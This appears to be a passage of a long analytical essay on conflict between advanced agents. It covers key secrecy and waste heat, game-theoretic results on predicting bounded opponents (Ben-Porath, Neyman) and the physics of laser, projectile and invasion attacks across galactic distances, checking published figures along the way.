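Stealing the key may be easier for an attacker than guessing it. Erasing a 256-bit key takes almost no energy, but the defender has to do it before losing control, and a surprise attack may not leave enough time. Spare copies protect the defender against losing the key by accident, but they give the attacker more places to find it, and the defender has to erase them all. Using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, the defender could split the key into five shares, each kept at a different site, so that any three shares are enough to reconstruct it, but two reveal nothing about it. An attacker would then have to capture three sites to get the energy, though it could deprive the defender of that energy by destroying three.

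If a defender only wants to deny energy to a conqueror, destroying it may be simpler. Gordon Mohr suggested this in a comment on Linksvayer's post, and Carl Shulman compared it to setting oil wells on fire. In Shulman's example, the defender can destroy 25 per cent of its reserves, and the attacker would lose another 5 per cent by fighting. The attacker would therefore gain 70 per cent of the reserves through conquest, so it should accept an offer of 71 per cent, handed over very gradually. Encrypting the energy is better than destroying it only if some part of the defender survives with the key and can unlock the store when the danger has passed.

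Neither hiding energy nor encrypting it deters an agent that doesn't want it. Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, described "destructive" systems, which aim to use up free energy as fast as possible, and "murderous" ones, which aim to destroy other systems. Encrypting a store of energy gives these systems no reason to trade. A rival that only wants the defender out of the way doesn't need the key either. Secrecy protects the defender only if it also hides the defender's location.

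### Waste heat

A machine's position is hard to hide because every working machine gives off heat, which in space leaves it mostly as infrared light. The 1,000-tonne defender described earlier could radiate 27 megawatts at 1,000 K. From 150 million kilometres away, the Earth's distance from the Sun, a telescope with a one-square-metre mirror would receive about 2,600 of the defender's photons per second. From one light-year away, the same telescope would receive one photon every 18 days, far too few to distinguish from the sky's background light.

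The defender can make itself fainter by storing its heat in cold matter for a while. It can also send its heat away from the attacker, if it knows where the attacker's telescopes are and none is in that direction. Or it can spread the heat over radiators barely warmer than the 2.7 K sky. At 3 K, radiating each kilowatt would take nearly 700 square kilometres of radiator, and a sheet that size would block the light of stars behind it.

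Working slowly is more practical, because a slow reversible computer produces little heat. But this goes against the rest of Omohundro's advice for an agent in conflict, which is to act fast and keep changing its form. Every rearrangement and use of a cipher adds to the heat that reveals the defender. Decoys could confuse the attacker, but a convincing one has to radiate as much as the defender, so nine decoys would make the defender's energy run out ten times as fast.

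## Predicting an opponent with limited memory

A defender gains protection from moving or rearranging itself only while the attacker can't predict its next move. Game theorists have studied how much memory an attacker needs to predict it, mostly using a game called matching pennies.

In each round, an attacker and a defender show heads or tails at the same moment. The attacker wins a penny from the defender if the two sides match, and loses a penny if they don't. This models a defender that moves to one of two shelters in every round while the attacker fires at one of them. A defender that tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, whatever the attacker does. If the defender's moves follow a pattern, an attacker that works it out can win nearly every round.

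### Machines with a fixed number of states

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and its current state and the opponent's last move together determine its next state. For example, a machine that alternates between heads and tails needs two states. The number of states measures the machine's memory.

Suppose a game is repeated forever, the defender's machine has n states, and the attacker's has at least as many. Each side picks its machine in secret, possibly at random, but the machines then play deterministically. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath 1991, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1993) proved that the attacker's extra states barely help unless there are exponentially many of them. If the attacker has Q(n) states and ln Q(n)/n tends to zero as n grows, the attacker's average winnings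 tend to what it could guarantee in a single round. In matching pennies, for example, they tend to zero even if the attacker has n¹⁰⁰ states.

The defender achieves this by choosing a random list of n moves and repeating it forever. Suppose the defender has 10,000 states and the attacker has 10¹⁸. From any given starting state, each guess the attacker makes during a pass through the list has an even chance of being right, because each move is independent of the earlier ones. The chance that it guesses at least 55 per cent of the 10,000 moves correctly is therefore at most e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². The attacker can start a pass in any of 10¹⁸ states, so the chance that even one of them does this well is below 1 in 5,000. Almost any list the defender picks will therefore keep the attacker below 55 per cent in every pass, although the attacker has a hundred trillion times as many states.

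An attacker with exponentially more memory states than the defender can win. If it knows that the defender repeats a sequence of n moves, it can record the sequence once and then play it back. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences, so the attacker needs at least that many states. Against defenders that also react to the attacker's moves, Ben-Porath's attacker works through a list of all n-state machines. It assumes that the defender is the first machine and plays the best reply until it loses a round, then moves on to the next.

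That list is very long, since there are about 10²⁴ machines with ten states. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, shortened it by observing that an attacker that intends to keep winning only needs to know what the defender does while losing. Machines with up to ten states have fewer than 41,000 patterns of play while losing. Makarov proved that an attacker whose number of states is 2ⁿ times some fixed power of n can beat every n-state defender in all but finitely many rounds, and that no attacker with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ states can.

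Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, showed that an attacker with fewer states than that, about 1.999ⁿ, still wins almost every round on average. It is an open problem how well much smaller attackers can do if their number of states is still exponential in n.

An attacker that wins all but finitely many rounds can still lose a great many. If it works by guessing and checking, it loses a round for every wrong guess, and it may make around 2ⁿ wrong guesses against a defender with n states. For a defender with 300 states, that is about 10⁹⁰ lost rounds. Neyman and Spencer report that an attacker with unlimited memory can win almost every round once the game is much longer than n log n rounds. For a 10,000-state defender, n log n is on the order of 100,000.

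### From states to bits

A defender with b bits of memory has n = 2ᵇ possible states. To predict it, an attacker needs about 2ⁿ states, which takes on the order of 2ᵇ bits of memory. If matter holds one bit per atomic nucleus, or about 10²⁵ bits per kilogram, predicting a 100-bit defender takes roughly 130 tonnes of memory, and predicting a 200-bit defender takes memory with the mass of 80,000 Suns.

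These figures greatly overstate the defender's advantage, because Ben-Porath's measure counts a machine's states but not the rule that assigns a move to each of them. The defender's 100 bits only record its position in a list of 1.3 × 10³⁰ random moves, and storing that list also takes 130 tonnes. With the list included, the two sides need about the same amount of memory.

Omohundro recognised in his 2010 slides that the number of states is a poor measure of a real computer. He suggested counting both memory and computation against a machine, since a real machine has to work out its next state. Ben-Porath's model also leaves out the difficulty of choosing a strategy, as he stated explicitly. His players can compare every machine they are able to build, and only the machines are limited.

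The theorem also matters less if the defender can randomise during play. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, calls the theory of such games trivial when the machines can make random moves. In matching pennies, no attacker can expect to win more than half the rounds against a machine that has a single state and tosses a fair coin. An advanced agent could get its randomness from radioactive decay. But if the agent is spread over many sites, its parts may need to know one another's moves in advance, in which case they must share a list of moves or a way of generating one.

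### Unpredictability from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator lets the defender replace the list with a seed of a few hundred bits. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows when this is safe.

A player with too few random bits isn't safe against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In matching pennies, a player needs one random bit per round. If it has only 900 bits for 1,000 rounds and uses them in the first 900, a perfect predictor wins half of those rounds on average and all of the last 100, for a total of 550. No other way of spreading the bits across the rounds reduces that total. Hubáček and colleagues credit this result to Budinich and Fortnow's *Repeated Matching Pennies* (2011). They extend the need for randomness in every round to all two-player zero-sum games where optimal play in a single round requires randomness.

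Against an opponent that can run only efficient programs, a short seed is enough if one-way functions exist. Hubáček and colleagues proved that without one-way functions, an efficient opponent can profit from any player whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The opponent plays safely while it watches for a number of rounds proportional to the length of the seed. A learning algorithm can then predict the player's next move well enough to exploit it. The proof guarantees only a small profit, because the opponent uses the prediction in a single round. Nobody knows how much more an efficient opponent could win.

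| How the defender chooses its moves | What the defender stores | What the attacker needs to predict them |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a secret list of n random moves | n bits, plus its place in the list | About n bits and one pass through the list |
| Expands a 256-bit seed | 256 bits, plus its place in the sequence | A record of a few hundred moves and up to 2²⁵⁶ trials |
| Tosses a coin in every round | Nothing | Prediction is impossible |

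With a seed, the attacker's task is exponentially harder than the defender's. However, the attacker lacks the time to try all the seeds, and extra memory helps it only if it reduces that time. The defender's safety also depends on an unproven conjecture, which Ben-Porath's theorem doesn't require.

### Too few states to cheat

Players in matching pennies have no reason to cooperate, because whatever one wins the other loses, but in the prisoner's dilemma both can gain by cooperating. In the version Omohundro uses, each player gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets four points and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

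Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't help fully rational players. In the last round, cooperating can't affect any later round, so both defect. Both know this in the second-to-last round, so cooperating then can't earn them anything later either, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Over 1,000 rounds, each player gets 1,000 points instead of the 3,000 it would have had if both had always cooperated.

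This reasoning assumes that the players can tell when the last round has come. Suppose one player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The only way to score more than 3,000 against it is to cooperate 999 times and then defect, which gains one point. A machine that does this has to count the rounds, so it needs at least 1,000 states. A machine with fewer states must return to one it has already been in and repeat the same cycle of moves, so it can't save its only defection for the end. Its best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate throughout, which it can do by playing tit-for-tat itself, using just two states.

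Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) extended this to machines large enough to count the rounds. Its theorem covers machines with between N¹ᐟᵏ and Nᵏ states, where N is the number of rounds and k is any whole number. If N is large enough, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) in which average payoffs come within 1/k of full cooperation. For k = 10, a machine could have N¹⁰ states and still get within a tenth of a point of the cooperative payoff.

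Such machines have spare states that they could use for counting, so the equilibrium strategies must use up those states on something else. As Omohundro describes it, the players start with a long list of "calling cards", each a fixed sequence of cooperative and uncooperative moves. A player picks a card at random, sends its number and then plays the card. If the opponent plays the same card, they cooperate from then on. Otherwise the player defects forever. Neither player can tell which card the other will pick, so both have to remember them all.

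Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and each machine has about 32,000 states. A machine can store about 1,050 cards of 30 moves each. To count the rounds, it has to free 1,000 states by forgetting roughly 33 cards. There is then a 3 per cent chance that the opponent picks a forgotten card, in which case the machine would lose around 2,000 points over the rest of the game. Counting the rounds would therefore gain it one point but lose it more than 60 on average.

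This simple version fails for machines with more than about two million states, because the cards they would have to forget are too small a share of the total. One remedy is to make later moves depend on the card as well. A cheating machine then has to remember the card while it counts, so it needs a separate counter for each card.

Neyman later found that cooperation can be an equilibrium in a long game even if one machine has unlimited memory, as long as the other machine's number of states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds. If both have exponentially many states, the players again defect in every round.

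Converting states to bits shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Counting to a million takes only 20 bits, so any useful computer can count rounds well enough to cheat tit-for-tat. Neyman's later condition requires the smaller agent's memory, in bits, to be small compared with the number of rounds. If a one-kilogram memory holds 10²⁵ bits, playing that many rounds at one per nanosecond would take about 300 million years. Advanced agents would rarely be this short of memory unless most of it was already in use.

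Omohundro argued that if memory and computation use up a machine's resources, a counter uses more than the extra point is worth, which makes tit-for-tat "the dominant strategy". That depends on the stakes, since twenty bits of memory use almost no resources and a physical agent could gain an asteroid by defecting in the last round. A dominant strategy must also be the best reply to everything the opponent might do, and tit-for-tat isn't, since it loses a point by cooperating in the first round against an opponent that always defects. At most, the argument shows that tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium under all of Neyman's conditions, so his theorems show that cooperation can be stable, but not that agents will achieve it.

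### Mutually assured distraction

The calling cards gave Omohundro the idea that agents can use up one another's capacity to do harm. His 2009 slides summarise the theorem as a cooperative solution in which bounded agents "use up their processing in signalling". He applied this to conflict in mutually assured distraction, where each agent uses its own complexity to waste its rivals' resources. The name is a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

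The calling cards differ from this because a player in Neyman's equilibrium willingly fills its own memory in return for nearly full cooperation. An agent in conflict would gain only a better chance of predicting its enemy by modelling the enemy's complexity. Ben-Porath's theorem is closer to conflict, and in his game the attacker can decline to be distracted. In matching pennies, an attacker that guesses at random wins half the rounds with no memory. Distraction can therefore make a rational attacker use resources worth no more than what it expects to gain by predicting instead of guessing.

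The threat of distraction is also weaker than the threat of mutual destruction. A small nuclear power can deter a large one because even a few bombs may cause unacceptable damage. Distraction only uses up resources, and the larger agent has more of them.

### Charging a stronger agent for cooperation

Omohundro proposes that a weak agent cooperate only if the stronger one solves a random problem, so the stronger agent must do work to gain cooperation. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed a similar requirement in 1992 to discourage junk email, with each sender solving a small puzzle.

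Suppose cooperation is worth 10¹² joules to the stronger agent, and each attempt to solve a puzzle takes either agent a nanojoule. The weaker agent picks a random 70-bit number, puts it through a one-way function and sends the result. The stronger agent has to try about 6 × 10²⁰ numbers on average to find the right one, which takes 6 × 10¹¹ joules. The weaker agent uses a nanojoule to set the puzzle and another to check the answer. With a 71-bit number, the stronger agent would need 1.2 × 10¹² joules on average, so it would refuse.

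The weaker agent can therefore make its rival do as much computing work as the weaker agent's cooperation is worth to it, however much larger the rival is. It can't demand more than that, so an agent with little to offer can demand little work. The stronger agent can also choose when to solve the puzzle and which processors to use, so it may keep most of its computing power free for other purposes.

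The weaker agent doesn't get any of the energy the stronger agent spends on the puzzle. It would usually do better to ask for half a trillion joules instead, unless it can't safely receive the energy or wants the stronger agent to have less. It must also be ready to refuse cooperation if the puzzle goes unsolved, even though refusing may hurt it too. If the stronger agent doubts that the weaker one would refuse, it can ignore the puzzle and wait.

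### From repeated games to physical conflict

In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the other player still has all its states in the next round. A physical agent that rejects a puzzle can attack instead. If it can seize what the weaker agent has, it doesn't need cooperation, and the weaker agent can't use the puzzle to bargain.

Payoffs are also fixed in these games. A penny lost in round one counts as much as a penny won in round 1,000, so good and bad luck average out. Ben-Porath's payoff is an average over an infinite game, so no finite number of losses affects it. A real defender might not survive one of those losses. Even if it did, the loss could destroy part of its memory or give matter to the attacker, making the next round less equal.

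An attacker gains more from numbers when a hit can destroy the defender. Suppose a defender jumps at random between 1,000 positions, and a hit on its current position destroys it. No amount of memory or computing can predict its next position, but an attacker that fires one shot per round will destroy it after 1,000 rounds on average. With ten shots per round at different positions, the average falls to 100 rounds, and with 1,000 the attacker is certain to hit it in the first round. Matching pennies allows each player only one move per round, however large the player is, whereas a larger agent in a physical fight can cover many positions at once. The advantage it needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of positions instead of exponentially.

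The attacker may also be able to learn about the defender in ways the games don't allow. Ben-Porath's players see only each other's moves, but a physical attacker could also capture the list or the seed, just as it could capture an encryption key.

All of these games also assume that the players move simultaneously. If the attacker in matching pennies sees the defender's coin first, it can win every round with a two-state machine, with one state for heads and one for tails. Likewise, a defender can avoid every shot if it can see where each one is going and move out of the way in time. When agents are close together, the outcome may therefore depend on which one senses and reacts faster, and neither may need to predict anything. When they are far apart, each sees only what the other was doing when the light left it. Moves made within that delay are effectively simultaneous, so the attacker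 again has to predict the defender's next position.

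## How distance changes the balance between attack and defence

The longer light takes to travel between two agents, the more time a target has to move before a shot arrives. The most fully worked example is a war between neighbouring galaxies, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed in a November 2025 essay. Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the argument in a 2026 video. In this scenario, the attacker holds the Andromeda galaxy and the defender holds the Milky Way, about 2.5 million light years away. Each can use the energy of every star in its galaxy, neither has anything useful left to invent, and nothing travels faster than light.

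Millidge concluded that such a war would strongly favour a defender who had prepared for it. The attacker could use laser beams, projectiles travelling near the speed of light, or ships that slow down and invade.

### Laser beams

An attacker could surround its stars with collectors, known as Dyson spheres, and turn the starlight into laser beams. Wiblin puts their combined power at 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. At that power, the beams would destroy the Earth in about two milliseconds, not the "few microseconds" Wiblin gives, because scattering the Earth against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules. The Earth would have no warning in either case, because no signal can travel faster than the beams.

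Every beam spreads, and the amount depends on the width of the mirror. Consider light that leaves a flat emitter of width D at a small angle θ. Waves from two points half a width apart travel distances that differ by Dθ/2. If this difference is half a wavelength, the crests of one wave meet the troughs of the other, and each point in one half of the emitter cancels a point in the other half. The beam therefore fades to nothing at an angle of λ/D, where λ is the wavelength. For a round mirror the angle is 1.22λ/D, so at a distance L the beam has a radius of

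r = 1.22λL/D.

At a wavelength of one micrometre, a beam from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would spread to a radius of 29 million kilometres by the time it reached the Milky Way. An attacker would need a mirror 4.5 million kilometres wide to fit the beam onto the Earth. Narrowing it to a radius of 300 kilometres would take a mirror 96 million kilometres wide, or an array of smaller mirrors spread across that distance and kept precisely in phase.

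An anonymous critic objected in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* that Millidge had assumed mirrors only about 1,000 kilometres wide. The critic put the necessary width at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres and said Millidge's figure was off by ten orders of magnitude. The critic's own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres, so the error is five orders of magnitude.

Poor focus also matters less than this suggests. A beam of 10³⁵ watts spread over a disc 29 million kilometres in radius is still nearly 30 billion times as intense as sunlight on the Earth. It would start vaporising the surface at once, and in about 12 hours deliver enough energy to blow the planet apart.

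The attacker doesn't need mirrors scattered across a galaxy to act as a single mirror, which the critic also argued is impossible because no signal could cross the galaxy in time to keep their waves in step. The mirrors around each star can form a separate beam, and the power of beams that arrive at the same place adds up. The attacker can send out the firing schedule 100,000 years in advance.

Aiming is a more serious problem. The attacker sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it has to predict where a target will be after five million years. The Earth moves by its own radius every 214 seconds, so to hit it after five million orbits, the attacker would have to know the average length of the year to within about 43 microseconds. Without that precision, it could sweep the whole orbit, which is about 74,000 Earth-widths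 long. At two milliseconds per width, the sweep would take less than three minutes.

A machine that changes course at random is much harder to hit. Suppose a habitat, meaning any self-sufficient base in open space, can change its velocity unpredictably by up to 10 kilometres a second. After five million years it could be anywhere within 167 light years of where the attacker expected it to be. If a hit has to deliver 10¹⁰ joules per square metre, enough to vaporise about 15 centimetres of iron, covering every possible position would take 8 × 10⁴⁶ joules, or 25,000 years of the attacker's full power. A million-tonne habitat with a perfect engine needs about 5 × 10¹⁶ joules to change its velocity by 10 kilometres a second.

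Light takes 2L/c to travel from a target at distance L to the attacker and back. In that time, a target that can move unpredictably at speed v could reach any point within 2vL/c of where it was seen. If a hit requires F joules per square metre, covering that whole area takes πF(2vL/c)² joules, so the energy grows with the square of the distance. A better mirror hardly reduces it, because a narrower beam must be aimed at more points to cover the same area.

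This is why the main defence in Wiblin's account is to move hydrogen out of the stars and distribute it as fusion fuel to billions of habitats on random, changing orbits. The critic pointed out that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. The attacker could tell from that heat that the habitats exist, but would see their positions 2.5 million years out of date.

Equipment that can't move remains exposed to the beam. Millidge suggested sheltering some of this equipment behind a massive black hole, but the critic rightly objects that the hole's gravity would bend passing light inwards, so much of the beam would converge behind it.

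The critic also called the result circular because Millidge assumed that the two civilisations were about equally strong. The arithmetic above can be used to estimate roughly how much power a stronger attacker would need. Suppose the habitats are scattered at random over the Milky Way's disc, which is 100,000 light years wide, and the attacker sweeps the disc without knowing where they are. With 10³⁵ watts, it hits any given habitat once every 2.2 billion years on average. If each habitat can build a replacement every thousand years, the attacker needs more than 2.2 million times that power to destroy habitats faster than they are replaced. That is roughly the starlight of 20,000 galaxies.

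That multiple depends heavily on how tough the habitats are. If a flash of a million joules per square metre could disable them, perhaps by ruining thin radiators, the starlight of about two galaxies would be enough. The defender also needs enough raw material to keep rebuilding.

### Projectiles near the speed of light

A projectile can look for its target on the way and correct its course, so it can threaten habitats that a beam would miss. Launching one takes far more energy than a habitat needs to dodge it. A mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 0.9 of light speed, γ is 2.29 and each kilogram carries 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, or 28 megatons of TNT. One tonne would carry more than four times the energy of the world's nuclear weapons, which *MAD with Aliens?* puts at 6.5 gigatons.

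Published figures for such impacts need checking. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) gives 36 megatons for a 150-gram baseball at γ = 2, but the formula for relativistic kinetic energy gives 3.2 megatons.

The defender's warning time is the projectile's travel time minus the time light from the launch takes to arrive, or L/v − L/c, where L is the distance, v is the projectile's speed and c is the speed of light. Over 2.5 million light-years, a projectile at 0.9 of light speed takes 2.78 million years and light takes 2.5 million, which leaves 278,000 years of warning. Wiblin gives 250,000, apparently by taking a tenth of the light's travel time.

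| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Energy per kilogram (joules) | Warning if seen at launch | Warning if seen one light year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 million years | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 278,000 years | 41 days |
| 0.99 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 25,000 years | 3.7 days |
| 0.999 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2,500 years | 8.8 hours |

An attacker can therefore use extra energy to gain surprise. Reaching 0.999 of light speed takes about 17 times as much energy as reaching 0.9, and cuts the warning time by a factor of 111.

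All these warnings depend on the defender noticing the projectile. Yurtsever and Wilkinson suggested that an object moving extremely close to light speed might be detectable because it scatters the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang. But at 0.9 of light speed, it would scatter only around a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre of its front.

Collisions with gas are easier to see. In the Milky Way's disc, where there is about one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, the gas would deliver up to 120 kilowatts per square metre and heat the projectile's front to around 1,200 K. Between galaxies, where there is perhaps a millionth as much gas, the front would reach only about 40 K. A defender that watches only from inside its galaxy may therefore notice the projectile late. Wiblin recommends placing sensors far outside the galaxy and spreading thin clouds of dust across the likely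 approaches to slow projectiles and make them easier to see.

Once the defender has found a projectile, it needs only to make it miss, which takes far less energy than launching it. A million-tonne projectile at 0.9 of light speed carries 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules. The critic objected that deflection takes a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules to give that projectile a sideways speed of 25 metres a second. This is less than a millionth of the energy the attacker used, so the figure supports Millidge's conclusion.

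The critic overestimated the time available. The projectile covers the last light-hour in 4,000 seconds, so a sideways speed of 25 metres a second would move it 100 kilometres off course. But its light takes 3,600 of those seconds to reach the target. A defender with telescopes only at the target has 400 seconds left, and its laser pulse takes 189 of them to reach the projectile. To miss by the same distance in the remaining 211 seconds, the projectile must drift sideways at about 475 metres a second. Even if this takes 19 times as much energy, the attacker has still used about 60,000 times more than the defender. Telescopes and lasers posted farther out would recover most of the lost time.

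A projectile with engines can steer back towards its target. The defender then has to push it farther off course than its remaining fuel can correct, blind its sensors or wreck its engines. The projectile can also dodge the lasers, but dodging gets harder as it approaches because the delay in aiming at it shrinks.

The attacker's best reply may be to break up the projectile. A one-tonne projectile could split into a million one-gram pellets, each with the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT. Spread over a disc 100 kilometres in radius, the pellets would be about 180 metres apart, so at least one would probably hit any habitat much wider than that. A million pellets are also much harder to find and deflect than one large projectile.

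But small pellets are vulnerable to dust. A one-microgram speck would strike a pellet with the energy of 28 kilograms of TNT. A curtain with one such speck per square centimetre, covering a disc 1,000 kilometres in radius, would take about 31,000 tonnes of dust. The defender would have to place it across the pellets' path, far enough from the habitat for the wreckage to spread out before arriving. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anders Sandberg, who researches the long-term future, argued that dust may set a practical speed limit for any spacecraft, because beyond a certain speed the energy of an impact overwhelms the chemical bonds in any shield.

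Only an advanced civilisation could build these defences. *MAD with Aliens?* considers a simple interstellar probe approaching the Earth at 0.12 of light speed. Sensors like those of the Hubble Space Telescope might detect its heat at 10 to 20 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which the paper equates to 12 to 24 hours of warning. The warning falls to about 10 to 20 hours after allowing for the time the probe's light takes to arrive.

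### Invasion fleets and self-replicating probes

Beams and projectiles can destroy the defender's resources but can't capture them. For that, the attacker has to send machines that stop at their destination, and stopping with a rocket takes fuel. When a ship of mass m throws out a small mass of fuel dm at exhaust speed u, its own speed changes by u·dm/m. Adding up these changes gives a total of u ln(m₀/m₁), where m₀ is the mass with fuel and m₁ the mass without it. The ratio m₀/m₁ therefore grows exponentially with the change in speed. Near the speed of light, the formula becomes

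m₀/m₁ = ((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c))^(c/2u).

The table gives the mass the attacker must send for each kilogram that comes to rest in the Milky Way. An exhaust speed of a tenth the speed of light is close to the most that hydrogen fusion could provide. An exhaust of pure light is the theoretical ideal.

| Cruising speed as a fraction of light speed | Length of the journey | Kilograms sent per kilogram landed, fusion exhaust | Kilograms sent per kilogram landed, light exhaust |
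|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 million years | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 million years | 243 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 million years | 2.5 million | 4.4 |

These figures assume that lasers at home push the ship up to speed. If the ship has to carry fuel for accelerating as well as braking, the ratio is squared, and the fusion ship at 0.9 of light speed needs about six trillion kilograms for each kilogram landed. Wiblin describes the extra load for braking as "basically the same amount again", which is a large understatement because the ship first has to accelerate its braking fuel.

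The critic pointed out that a ship could avoid most of this penalty by braking with a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against the thin gas between the stars. Braking this way would still reveal the ship, because a ship arriving at 0.9 of light speed must shed at least 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules per kilogram, some of it as radiation. A braking rocket is also conspicuous because it has to point its exhaust towards the defender. Wiblin expects the slowdown to last thousands of years, after which the fleet would face the defender's local industry while millions of light years from its own supplies. He concludes that invasion could work only late in a war, after bombardment has badly weakened the defender.

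A small self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann machine, avoids some of these difficulties because it builds everything else from local material. If a one-kilogram probe doubled its mass every year, it would reach the mass of the Moon in 76 years. It could then build lasers with aiming delays of years or centuries instead of millions of years, which would remove most of the protection the defender gets from distance.

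At first the probe is tiny compared with the defender, so the defender can easily destroy it if the landing is detected in time. News of a landing travels only 76 light years in 76 years, so the defender needs guards within a few tens of light years of any unused matter. The guards also have to keep working under bombardment. If they miss one landing in a million and the attacker sends a billion probes, a thousand will get through.

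### Hidden retaliation

Wiblin also advises the defender to hide weapons for a counter-attack. These would make attacking less attractive, though they would not save the defender from a first strike. *MAD with Aliens?* notes that interstellar deterrence carries less risk of accidental war than nuclear deterrence on Earth. Interstellar weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, so a civilisation doesn't have to keep its own ready to launch within minutes. Neighbouring civilisations might also see the attack and join in, according to the magazine Nautilus.

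The threat of counter-attack is weaker against an attacker that has scattered its habitats, since the defender would have the same problem aiming across 2.5 million light years as the attacker did. But an attacker that powers its beams with starlight needs large collectors around its stars, and these are fixed targets for the defender's lasers.

### Weapons that spread by themselves

Scattering does not protect against a weapon that could destroy a whole galaxy from a single starting point. Jordan Stone argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that somebody would eventually use one. Possible weapons include self-replicating probes and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. A large enough concentration of energy might then tip a small region into a lower state, and the change would spread outwards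 at light speed and tear apart all matter it reached, with no warning and no known defence.

Stone guessed that vacuum decay has a 50 per cent chance of being possible, and would certainly end a galactic civilisation if it happened. Stone also guessed that self-replicating machines are certainly possible, and would have a 75 per cent chance of ending such a civilisation.

In this argument, the danger grows with the number of settled star systems. If each of N systems has a chance p of releasing such a weapon in any century, the chance that none has done so after t centuries is (1 − p)^(Nt). With 100 billion systems and a chance of one in a trillion per system per century, the chance that at least one has released it reaches 99 per cent after about 4,600 years.

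This calculation assumes that a vacuum decay weapon is possible. If physics rules it out, the chance of its use is zero however many systems there are, so by Stone's own guess the overall risk can't exceed 50 per cent. An agent that wants to keep using resources also has no reason to destroy itself along with everyone else. Stone replied that some agents, such as one built to end suffering by any means, might not care about survival. The argument is therefore strongest in a galaxy whose inhabitants have very different goals.

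Self-replicating probes are a different case, because they travel slower than light and need matter to grow. A commenter on Stone's post made the same distinction, arguing that a civilisation could defend itself against probes and that most of the other threats rest on doubtful physics.

Another commenter suggested that ships flying apart at nearly the speed of light would put some survivors permanently out of reach. Permanent escape depends on cosmic expansion, which carries distant galaxies away so fast that light leaving here now will never reach them. Sandberg made this point in the 80,000 Hours interview, calling even vacuum decay "only a local problem". In a universe that wasn't expanding, flight would only delay the end. If a ship travelling at 0.9 of light speed had a head start of 1,000 light years, vacuum decay would catch it after 10,000 years.

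Stone also expected conflicts between star systems to favour the attacker in the long run, arguing that destruction has always outpaced defence. People spent centuries building countries that nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour. But nuclear weapons can do this because cities don't move, so the example is weak evidence about mobile habitats.

### From crowded orbits to open space

Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. He considered Earth orbit dangerous because everything there is close together and moving fast, but a missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the target time to move. He was less sure about intermediate scales. Better propulsion might make whole star systems easy to reach again. He stressed that the answer depends partly on physics.

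The energy formula for beams shows how steeply the balance changes with distance. The table assumes that the target can change its velocity unpredictably by one kilometre a second, and that a hit again requires 10¹⁰ joules per square metre.

| Distance to the target | Time for light to go there and back | Radius of the target's possible positions | Energy to cover them all (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
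| 1,000 km | 0.007 seconds | 7 metres | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Earth to Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 km | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Earth to Sun | 17 minutes | 1,000 km | 3 × 10²² |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 630 million km | 1.3 × 10³⁴ |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 17 light years | 8 × 10⁴⁴ |

The first two rows overstate the defender's advantage, because hardly any machine could change its speed that much in a few seconds. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, an attacker with a Dyson sphere could cover every possible position in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. For each moving target, it would need about a year of its star's output at ten light years, and 65 billion years of output at 2.5 million light years.

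Between neighbouring stars, the outcome of an attack depends largely on what the defender has built. An attacker ten light years away could blow up an Earth-sized planet with about a week of its own star's energy output, if it could focus the beam tightly enough. Destroying a thousand independently moving habitats would take about a thousand years.

Sandberg said in the 80,000 Hours interview that an attacker generally needs less destructive energy when it has more information. An attacker that knows exactly where its enemy is can aim a laser at the heart, while one with only a vague idea has to blow up the whole area. If it knows enough about what the enemy believes, it might win with a persuasive letter. Sandberg therefore worried more about computer viruses and manipulative ideas than about explosions. If the habitats in the other galaxy planned their movements in advance, an attacker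 with a spy among them could learn those plans without waiting for light to show the movements.

### Agents that share a planet

The speed of light gives two agents on Earth almost no protection from each other. A radio signal reaches the far side of the planet in about 0.07 seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 metres a second moves only 40 metres during the signal's round trip. A missile travelling at seven kilometres a second would take about 48 minutes to reach the far side, while malicious software could arrive in a fraction of a second.

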